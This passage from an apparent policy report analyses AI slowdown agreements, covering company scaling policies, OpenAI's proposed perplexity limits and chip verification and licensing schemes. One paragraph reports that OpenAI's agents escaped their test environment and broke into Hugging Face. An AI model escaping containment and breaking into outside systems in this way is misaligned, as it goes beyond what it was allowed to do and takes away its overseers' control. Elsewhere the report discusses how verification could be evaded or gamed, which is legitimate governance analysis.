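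None of these arrangements contains a reciprocal, conditional step. The dialogue commits the two countries to meet, the channel lets them talk in a crisis, and the Shenzhen understanding states a principle. The Manchester Compact, as announced, sets standards for each country to meet regardless of what the others have done.

The two governments have also taken steps in a different order from the one in MIRI's appendix. The incident channel, which resembles part of Stage Two, came before the Shenzhen understanding, which resembles the joint declaration in Stage One. The governments have not announced the chip tracking or the exchange of chip data that Stage One also includes. Nobody had agreed to follow the appendix, but these differences show how little the early steps depend on one another.

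### Objections to limits between states

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, but argue that racing is more dangerous and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the lead may be smaller than it looks. But a government that puts the risk far below 10 per cent, or fears Chinese dominance more, would have little reason to accept this argument.

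China might object for the opposite reason. The draft would let American companies keep running their existing models but restrict research into better AI chips and how to make them, a field in which China is trying to catch up. China would also need American consent to buy foreign chipmaking equipment. A bargain requiring both countries to stop at the same time might therefore seem unequal to both.

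Much of Scher and colleagues' draft is about finding secret projects through inspections, intelligence and protected whistleblowers. They argue that large projects need so many chips and people that a determined rival would notice. They are less confident about detecting small ones, and concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unseen. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, so even an honest Chinese government might not know where all the chips in the country were.

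The limits in MIRI's draft apply mainly to training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more intrusive checks. Models have become far more capable since then. Anyone drafting an agreement today would have to decide whether to limit the use of models that companies have already trained.

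Some critics fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by gathering AI chips in a few places and monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain unrivalled power. They suggest that as few as one to ten people might control it. To limit abuse, they would define the authorities' powers narrowly, share control between countries and make the process more open. This is a reasonable argument for preferring their plan to an uncontrolled race, but the new powers could still be abused. The United States and China would monitor where AI researchers worked and interview them, and whistleblowers would depend partly on protection from the governments they were exposing.

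In an online post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a country outside the agreement could not easily get the chips it would need to keep developing AI and overtake the members. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Members would share supervised computing power with countries that joined. They would refuse chips to countries that did not join and ban imports of those countries' AI services. An outsider's supply would also shrink as its chips wore out.

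This is a strong reply for the first few years, if the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands all take part. It weakens if outsiders find ways to train models with fewer chips, or if researchers move to countries without limits. The Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. Yet Scher and colleagues note that North Korea built nuclear weapons under sanctions, and they say that even one failure to stop superintelligence could be fatal.

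## Conditional commitments between AI developers

AI developers have published more detailed promises about dangerous AI than governments have, but many of these promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and dropped that promise in February 2026. It now commits to delaying its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors can show that they have the danger under control. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the leading companies adopt common limits, but did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

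### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of model ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

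The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

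Anthropic reasons that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose whether to keep it.

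The argument is sound for a single company. If four companies are equally advanced and one stops for a year, the public still faces the risk from the other three. But each of the four can reason the same way, and then all of them continue. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a promise that depends on what the others do is a natural way to try to escape it.

### Restraint clauses and release clauses

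A company can make its promise to hold back depend on its rivals in two ways. With a *restraint clause*, it will hold back if its rivals do. With a *release clause*, it holds back from the start but may stop if its rivals do not. The two clauses have the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When nobody knows, a company with a restraint clause may carry on, while one with a release clause must still hold back. This difference matters because developers keep much of their training secret.

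The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay stricter than the other developer. If every company followed that last rule, none could undercut another, but a single careless company could still lead the rest to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

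Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google could use this wording to justify waiting for its rivals to act first, or abandoning the protections if they don't follow. The framework does not specify how many rivals must act or how similar their measures must be.

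Anthropic's policy before 2026 also had a release clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this conditional promise with commitments that mostly apply only once it has good evidence about its competitors.

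The main conditional commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
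| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor cannot show that it has contained the risk | No commitment to delay |

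Anthropic leaves open the case in the last row, which is probably the most dangerous. The company adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but this only promises that it will think about pausing.

The commitment in the second row is a true restraint clause, but it will rarely apply. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all five meet it is then only 59 per cent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of these situations applies.

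If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to contain the risk first, and the result could be a deadlock like the one between Britain and Virginia in the 1780s. A promise can avoid this if it depends on the others' signatures instead of their performance. Some American states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. A state can therefore join early without risk. Developers could sign a pause on the same terms, although they would then need a way to enforce it.

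### The dispute over Anthropic's record

In a statement published on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to advance faster.

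Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but is convinced that developers need to slow down.

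Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same. He regards even Anthropic's safety standards as "woefully inadequate", in which case getting rivals to match them would do little to make up for the extra speed. Anthropic's example could plausibly persuade rivals to adopt practices that are easy to implement and observe, such as giving outside evaluators an employee's access to the company, which Anthropic has begun to do. It is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up a year's lead. But Anthropic's critics still have to explain why a pause by one company would make the public safer if the rest continued.

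OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down without waiting for the other. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Both companies will evidently give up some speed for nothing in return. But the delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

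### Earlier plans to slow down together

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a much more generous promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival met these conditions, so it could always find a reason to keep competing, and it was still competing with Anthropic in December 2026.

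In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year, with a new organization to back the agreement. But they thought stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

The same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. *Coordinated Pausing* considers four ways to run the scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor hired by all of them, or a law. The scheme is more reciprocal than current company policies, since one developer's discovery would require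 the others to pause related work. It also gives developers a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, unless someone else runs the tests.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve "humanity’s control over its own future". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

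OpenAI's suggested metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave the word or piece that came next, its *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

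Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so perplexity tracks the progress that matters. A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on training compute, which better methods gradually make ineffective. A company that needed only a tenth of the usual computation to train a strong model would still reach the same perplexity limit. A member of METR, a group that tests AI models, makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026).

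Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

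Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress the measure misses by comparing open models on an index that combines many tests. At a fixed perplexity, their scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models. So if the best models gained 10 points a year, models under a perplexity cap could still gain about 5. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though he doubts that the figure will carry over exactly to the leading companies' private models. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies under a cap would spend more on the methods it did not cover.

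Companies would also have a reason to game the test by making their models look worse at prediction than they are, whereas they usually want their models to score well. For example, a company might leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. Common limits would need several measures, and both companies seem to accept this. Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides perplexity, and Kaplan offers to work on shared ones.

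### Steps without an exchange

OpenAI's proposal divides progress into steps, but a company's next step does not depend on whether another company has completed its last one. A company earns the right to pass a limit by getting better at monitoring its own models. Altman and Brockman do not say how OpenAI should respond if it stopped at a limit and Anthropic trained past it. OpenAI could pass the limit too, but that would add to the danger the limit was meant to reduce. It would have little else to withhold, since neither company holds any security from the other.

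They also don't specify who would decide whether a company had enough safeguards. If each company decided for itself, it would have an interest in approving its own work. "Enough" is also as open to argument as Carmarthen's "a real Determination". The perplexity figure is more precise, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for it or get access to the model before its later training. If a company reported the figure only after a four-month training run, rivals could learn four months late that it had passed the limit.

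A company caught cheating might still lose researchers and face stricter regulation. In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who signed it might not stay at a company that secretly broke a limit. But a company that expects superintelligence to put it permanently ahead might decide that cheating is worth losing many of them.

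OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one small exchange. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of falling loss on 22 November, although he knew it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". No contract obliged Anthropic to reciprocate, and OpenAI could not have taken its figures back. The exchange was a sensible place to start because OpenAI risked little and could see at once whether Anthropic had followed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic could use it to propose a larger exchange.

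### Competition law

Two companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking competition law, although two governments can make the same agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. A court could treat an agreement to delay better models as an agreement to give customers less for their money.

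A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful, which was a matter for Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A court might well treat AI developers more leniently, since they would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public, while the carmakers held back one that would have protected it. But the developers would not know how a court would rule until after they had signed.

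Companies face less legal risk if each adopts a limit independently. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes that companies use the measure "individually". A promise to slow down only if a named rival does is better at deterring cheating, but it looks more like an illegal agreement. A law requiring every developer to observe the same limits would remove this problem, and American companies are generally free to lobby for one together. Amodei has asked Congress for rules including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

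### Investors and newcomers

Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors do not always punish a company for slowing down. They may have thought that a more careful company was worth more, or that six weeks hardly mattered. They could react very differently to a delay of a year. The rise also makes the delay less convincing to rivals as the kind of risky concession that Kydd describes, because it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up.

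An agreement between today's leading companies would not bind a company founded next year, or one in another country that refused to join. OpenAI expects that today's most advanced abilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". In June Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a company that continued could inherit the lead. Governments can impose a treaty's terms on companies within their borders, but a group of companies has no such power. Under Anthropic's restraint clause, one careless newcomer with a highly capable model would end its duty to match the others.

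### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer can propose a change to its policy, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the recent changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, the trust gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. But a rival considering a slowdown in return for Anthropic's restraint would have to allow for the possibility that the terms will change without notice.

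California law makes it only slightly harder for developers to weaken their safety frameworks. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it gives its reasons. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its commitments about competitors, so the law may not cover those commitments at all.

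In the 1780s Congress made a promise that the states could refuse to carry out. An AI developer has an advantage because its board can approve a promise and order the staff to keep it, without having to persuade thirteen legislatures. But the board can also cancel the promise without breaking it. The peace treaty remained in force when Virginia kept its courts closed, so Britain could still complain of a breach. Anthropic needed no other party's consent to drop its promise to pause, and once it did, the promise no longer applied.

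## Checking each step, and what AI rivals could hold as security

Inspectors could start counting AI chips as soon as two governments let them in, but nobody can yet reliably show a rival what those chips are computing. The early steps of an agreement should therefore cover large data centres that each side has declared, where a breach would be detected fastest. Where checks are too slow, each side could also hold a security. Future chip deliveries can work well as security between friendly countries, but rivals would probably need hardware that stops working unless both sides keep renewing its licence.

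### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

A government that wanted to break a limit on AI training could misuse a data centre its rivals know about or build one in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would therefore have inspectors check that each country was using its declared chips as it said and had no large group of undeclared ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that a developer's own reports do not replace outside checks.

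Counting chips is the easiest check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The visits would reveal where the chips were, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear bases were. A count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Power meters help a little, since idle chips draw less power, but a country trying to cheat could probably make a forbidden job look like a permitted one.

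Undeclared sites are harder to find, especially small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. One with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on that single test, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a determined government might hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

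Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that with further work, researchers could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors could also follow new chips from the few factories that make them, so the hidden stock would at least stop growing once an agreement began.

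### Recording what the chips do

Governments would need recording devices to find out what known chips are computing. Security features inside the chips could sign a record of each job. Devices outside the chips could also copy a sample of the data that passes between them, or measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the declared work should need.

The built-in features would give the clearest view, but today's are not secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Technicians could instead attach outside devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. Fitting it everywhere would take longer, because a thorough system might need a device for each of several million chips.

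*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about agreements needed soon, mainly because they assume governments will be much more willing to let inspectors in. AI has become far better at engineering since these reports appeared, which may shorten the work but could also help a cheat find flaws in the verification devices.

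Recording devices put a company's most valuable secrets at risk, since its models and training methods pass through the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to protect them. Network taps would record the traffic, and the system would immediately take a digital fingerprint of the records so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. Inspectors would later check a random sample on computers with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which each side would secure the checking centre against the other, and little more than a pass or fail result would leave it.

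Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, and they can reveal work that no device records. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would depend on many people keeping quiet. But a small, carefully chosen team might keep its secret for years, and developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Interviews can also expose trade secrets, unless both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask.

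The table compares these methods. The lags are assumptions, since they would depend on how often inspectors looked and how soon someone talked.

| Method | What it can reveal | Assumed lag | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and chip counts | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Up to a month, with monthly visits | Available now | Where the chips are and how many there are |
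| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Weeks to months | Available now for sites above about 10 megawatts | Few, though power records need the other side's help |
| Recording devices on chips or networks | What declared chips are computing | Days to a month | Two to five years of work | Models, data and training methods |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any breach that people know about | Months to years | Available now, but unreliable | Research plans |

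In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and find that some are much more mature than others. They want governments and companies to help test the methods, since a method is of little use if one side rejects its results. IFP, an American research institute, has recommended that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare such checks.

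### A cap on training and a ban on research

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government could discover a breach of the training limit much sooner than a breach of the research limits.

Suppose an agreement lasts for 24 monthly steps, and keeping either promise costs each government 1 a month, or 24 in total. The detection-lag formula then requires the continuing relationship to be worth at least (*L* + 1) × 24 ÷ 24, or *L* + 1, where *L* is the lag in months. These costs and all the lags below are assumptions, and the calculation assumes that each side eventually discovers every breach.

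| Promise | Assumed lag | What the relationship must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on declared training runs, with recording devices | 1 month | 2 |
| The same cap, with only inspectors, power records and interviews | 4 months | 5 |
| Ban on research into better algorithms by small teams | 18 months | 19 |
| The same ban, if breaches come to light only after the agreement ends | 23 months or more | 24 |

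A relationship worth 6 would be enough to support the cap even without the new devices, but far too little to support the research ban. If there were only an even chance that anyone ever noticed the research, the relationship would have to be worth at least 38, which is more than everything a side would give up by keeping the promise.

The cap has the shorter lag because a large run needs thousands of chips for months, in buildings that both sides know about. A few researchers testing an algorithm might use so little computing that their use fell within a sensor's margin of error, and few people would be able to report them. Baker and colleagues leave most computing on this scale out of their study, partly because checking it could mean intruding on ordinary computers.

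The formula probably understates the problem with the research ban. It treats every month of cheating as equally valuable, but one productive month might produce an algorithm that a government could store on a memory stick and use after the agreement ended. A ban could still slow progress by stopping open publication and large research programmes, but a government should not make a large concession in return for a promise whose breach it might never discover.

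The low figures for the cap apply only to declared data centres. A country could keep to the cap there and train a model elsewhere, so the promise is worth much less until both sides have looked for hidden chips. The second step of an agreement might therefore be to count all of each country's chips, before either side gives up any training.

### Whether there is still time to respond

Discovering a breach helps little if the cheater is already too far ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months ahead of the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breach and restart its own work.

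The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to a breach. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that their computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.7. If the leader takes seven months to discover a breach and another month to restart, it would respond in time at the beginning of the pause and barely in time after a year, but too late after two.

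Gan also works out how much checking it takes to deter a cheat. If inspectors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of discovering it within *w* months is

1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breach is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. If others discover a breach in time, the result is an open race. A country will therefore prefer to cooperate if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. That threshold is encouragingly low, though at that level a breach would still succeed about two times in three.

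As *w* shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep the chance at 32 per cent. In the example, *w* falls below 6.9 months about 19 months into the pause, and from then on inspection costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement could last almost 32 months if inspection cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to sign if it cost twice as much.

These dates come from assumed values and should not guide a real timetable. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a disaster for the leader, even though the leader in the example would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts. A government that cared only about finishing first would have more time. Still, a fixed inspection schedule seems to get less adequate every month if both sides keep accumulating chips, so an agreement should either limit new chips or make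 the checks more frequent over time.

### Chips as security, and the example of the UAE

The forts were poor security for the debts because Britain profited from keeping them and because the occupation put little pressure on the people who could get the debts paid. Security held by AI rivals could have the same faults, and it might also lose its value before the exchange was complete.

Governments already use chip sales as a kind of security. In 2024 the United States let Microsoft send advanced chips to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on condition that Microsoft kept out staff from countries under an American arms embargo, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). In May 2025 the two governments signed a broader AI partnership, which reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them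 for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

American companies received chip licences first. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) quotes a Microsoft executive who expected the company's latest licence to lead to licences for other American companies and possibly for G42. Later that month the United States approved up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of G42's reported share for one year. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* notes that G42 first had to accept strict security and reporting rules. If G42 had broken them, the United States could have withheld the remaining chips.

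In March 2026 American officials confirmed that the UAE would keep its access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). The first chips under the partnership arrived in May. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into its most favoured group of countries, and the Emirati government, G42 and several American companies no longer needed a licence for each purchase (Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

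The department kept some control. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widened the exceptions to licensing without abolishing the licence requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that approval applies to particular organizations. The department could therefore presumably withdraw it from a company that broke the security rules.

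Still, the United States eased its export controls on the UAE only two months after the first chips arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites the UAE's defence partnership and its support in the war with Iran as the main reasons. The UAE had also promised to protect American technology, but that promise was not evidence that it had done so. In January the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had urged the Commerce Department to publish its requirements for G42, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the company had met them.

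People also argued about who would profit from the July rule, which promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment does not prove that business interests shaped the decision, but it illustrates how a government that gains from chip sales may release its security too early, whereas Britain had a financial reason to keep its security at Detroit for too long.

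The UAE can also withhold investment. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and presumably most of that was still to come when the first chips arrived. Each country therefore has a reason to keep the other satisfied for years, even if no particular shipment depends on a particular investment.

Washington can also tighten its rules again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to some data centres abroad and began requiring licences for five more countries. But a new rule cannot bring back chips that a buyer already has, so the security is whatever the seller has not yet delivered, as with the builder's instalments.

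This works with the UAE partly because the United States wants its partner to have the chips. The United States would gain a strategic advantage by withholding them from China, so China would have good reason to doubt that deliveries would ever resume. The chips also serve as security only until the buyer can make equally good ones itself. American chips might help China's engineers design better ones, in which case each shipment would make the next one less valuable.

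### Rented computing, shared benefits and deposits

A country could rent computing power to another instead of selling it chips. The owner could then cut off its customer within minutes, and the customer would get access to newer chips as the owner upgraded. But the owner might gain from a dispute, because it could use the idle chips for its own work. The customer could also keep any model it had already trained and downloaded.

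Access to AI models has similar strengths. Baker and colleagues list a duty to share one's best models among the rules governments might want to verify, and the loss of shared benefits among the possible penalties for a breach. A developer could stop serving a model to another country while the two investigated a complaint, but it could not take back a medicine the other country had already designed with the model. Access would also lose its value quickly if the agreement covered only a named model, because a better one might appear within months. The developer would need to keep sharing its newest models, and the other country would need a way to check that the developer was not withholding a better one.

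Deposits with a third party avoid some of these difficulties, since neither government would profit from holding the other's money. But the value of cheating may grow much faster than the deposit. Suppose a breach is worth $10 billion at first and doubles in value every six months. After two years it would be worth $160 billion, and a $10 billion deposit would cover only a sixteenth of that. Governments could add to their deposits over time, but they would have to find more money just as the temptation to leave was growing.

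Most large banks also answer to a government that might freeze the money in an unrelated dispute. Deposits may suit AI developers better than governments, because courts can enforce a contract between companies. However, a large company could probably afford to lose any sum it was willing to deposit.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Engineers could also build chips that need regular permission to keep running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor housed with an AI chip in a protective case. The processor can confirm what the chip has been doing, refuse to run work that breaks agreed rules, and require an operating licence. The device disables itself if somebody tampers with it.

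Suppose each licence lasts for 30 days, and the United States and China must both approve every renewal. If the United States discovers that China has broken the agreement, it can refuse to renew, and the licensed chips in China will stop within 30 days without anyone having to enter a data centre. The United States could also answer a small breach by refusing licences for only a tenth of the chips. The chips could start again once the two sides had settled the dispute.

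Each country would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the countries could design the device together and justify every choice, or that each could supply its own processor and have the device lock if the processors disagreed. They also suggest that each country could make the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make the cases hard to open.

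Inspectors would then have to check that factories followed the design. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. For a batch of 100, the chance would fall below 10 per cent. Such sampling is useful against a country that wants to train a large model in secret, since that would take thousands of altered chips. It gives little protection against the theft of a finished model, for which a single altered device might be enough.

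Deciding who can stop the chips may be harder than building them. If a suspension needs both governments' consent, the accused one can refuse, as with the council in MIRI's draft. If either government can block a licence renewal, it can also threaten the other's economy during an unrelated dispute. The accused country could block licences in return, and fear of this might deter both from making false complaints. But a single mistake could then shut down much of the computing in both countries. The design by Aarne and Petrie includes basic fallback rules, so a dispute might limit the chips to ordinary uses without turning them off.

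| Security | Can the holder return it or cut it off? | Who gains while the holder withholds it? | Does it keep its value as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forts | A garrison could leave in a day | Britain | It changed slowly |
| Future chip deliveries | The seller can stop new chips but not recall old ones | A seller that wants its rival to fall behind | Until the buyer can make its own |
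| Rented computing | Within minutes | The owner, if it uses the chips itself | Yes, if the owner upgrades |
| Access to AI models | Within minutes, but not what users have already made with them | The developer's country, if the other falls behind | Only if it includes the newest models |
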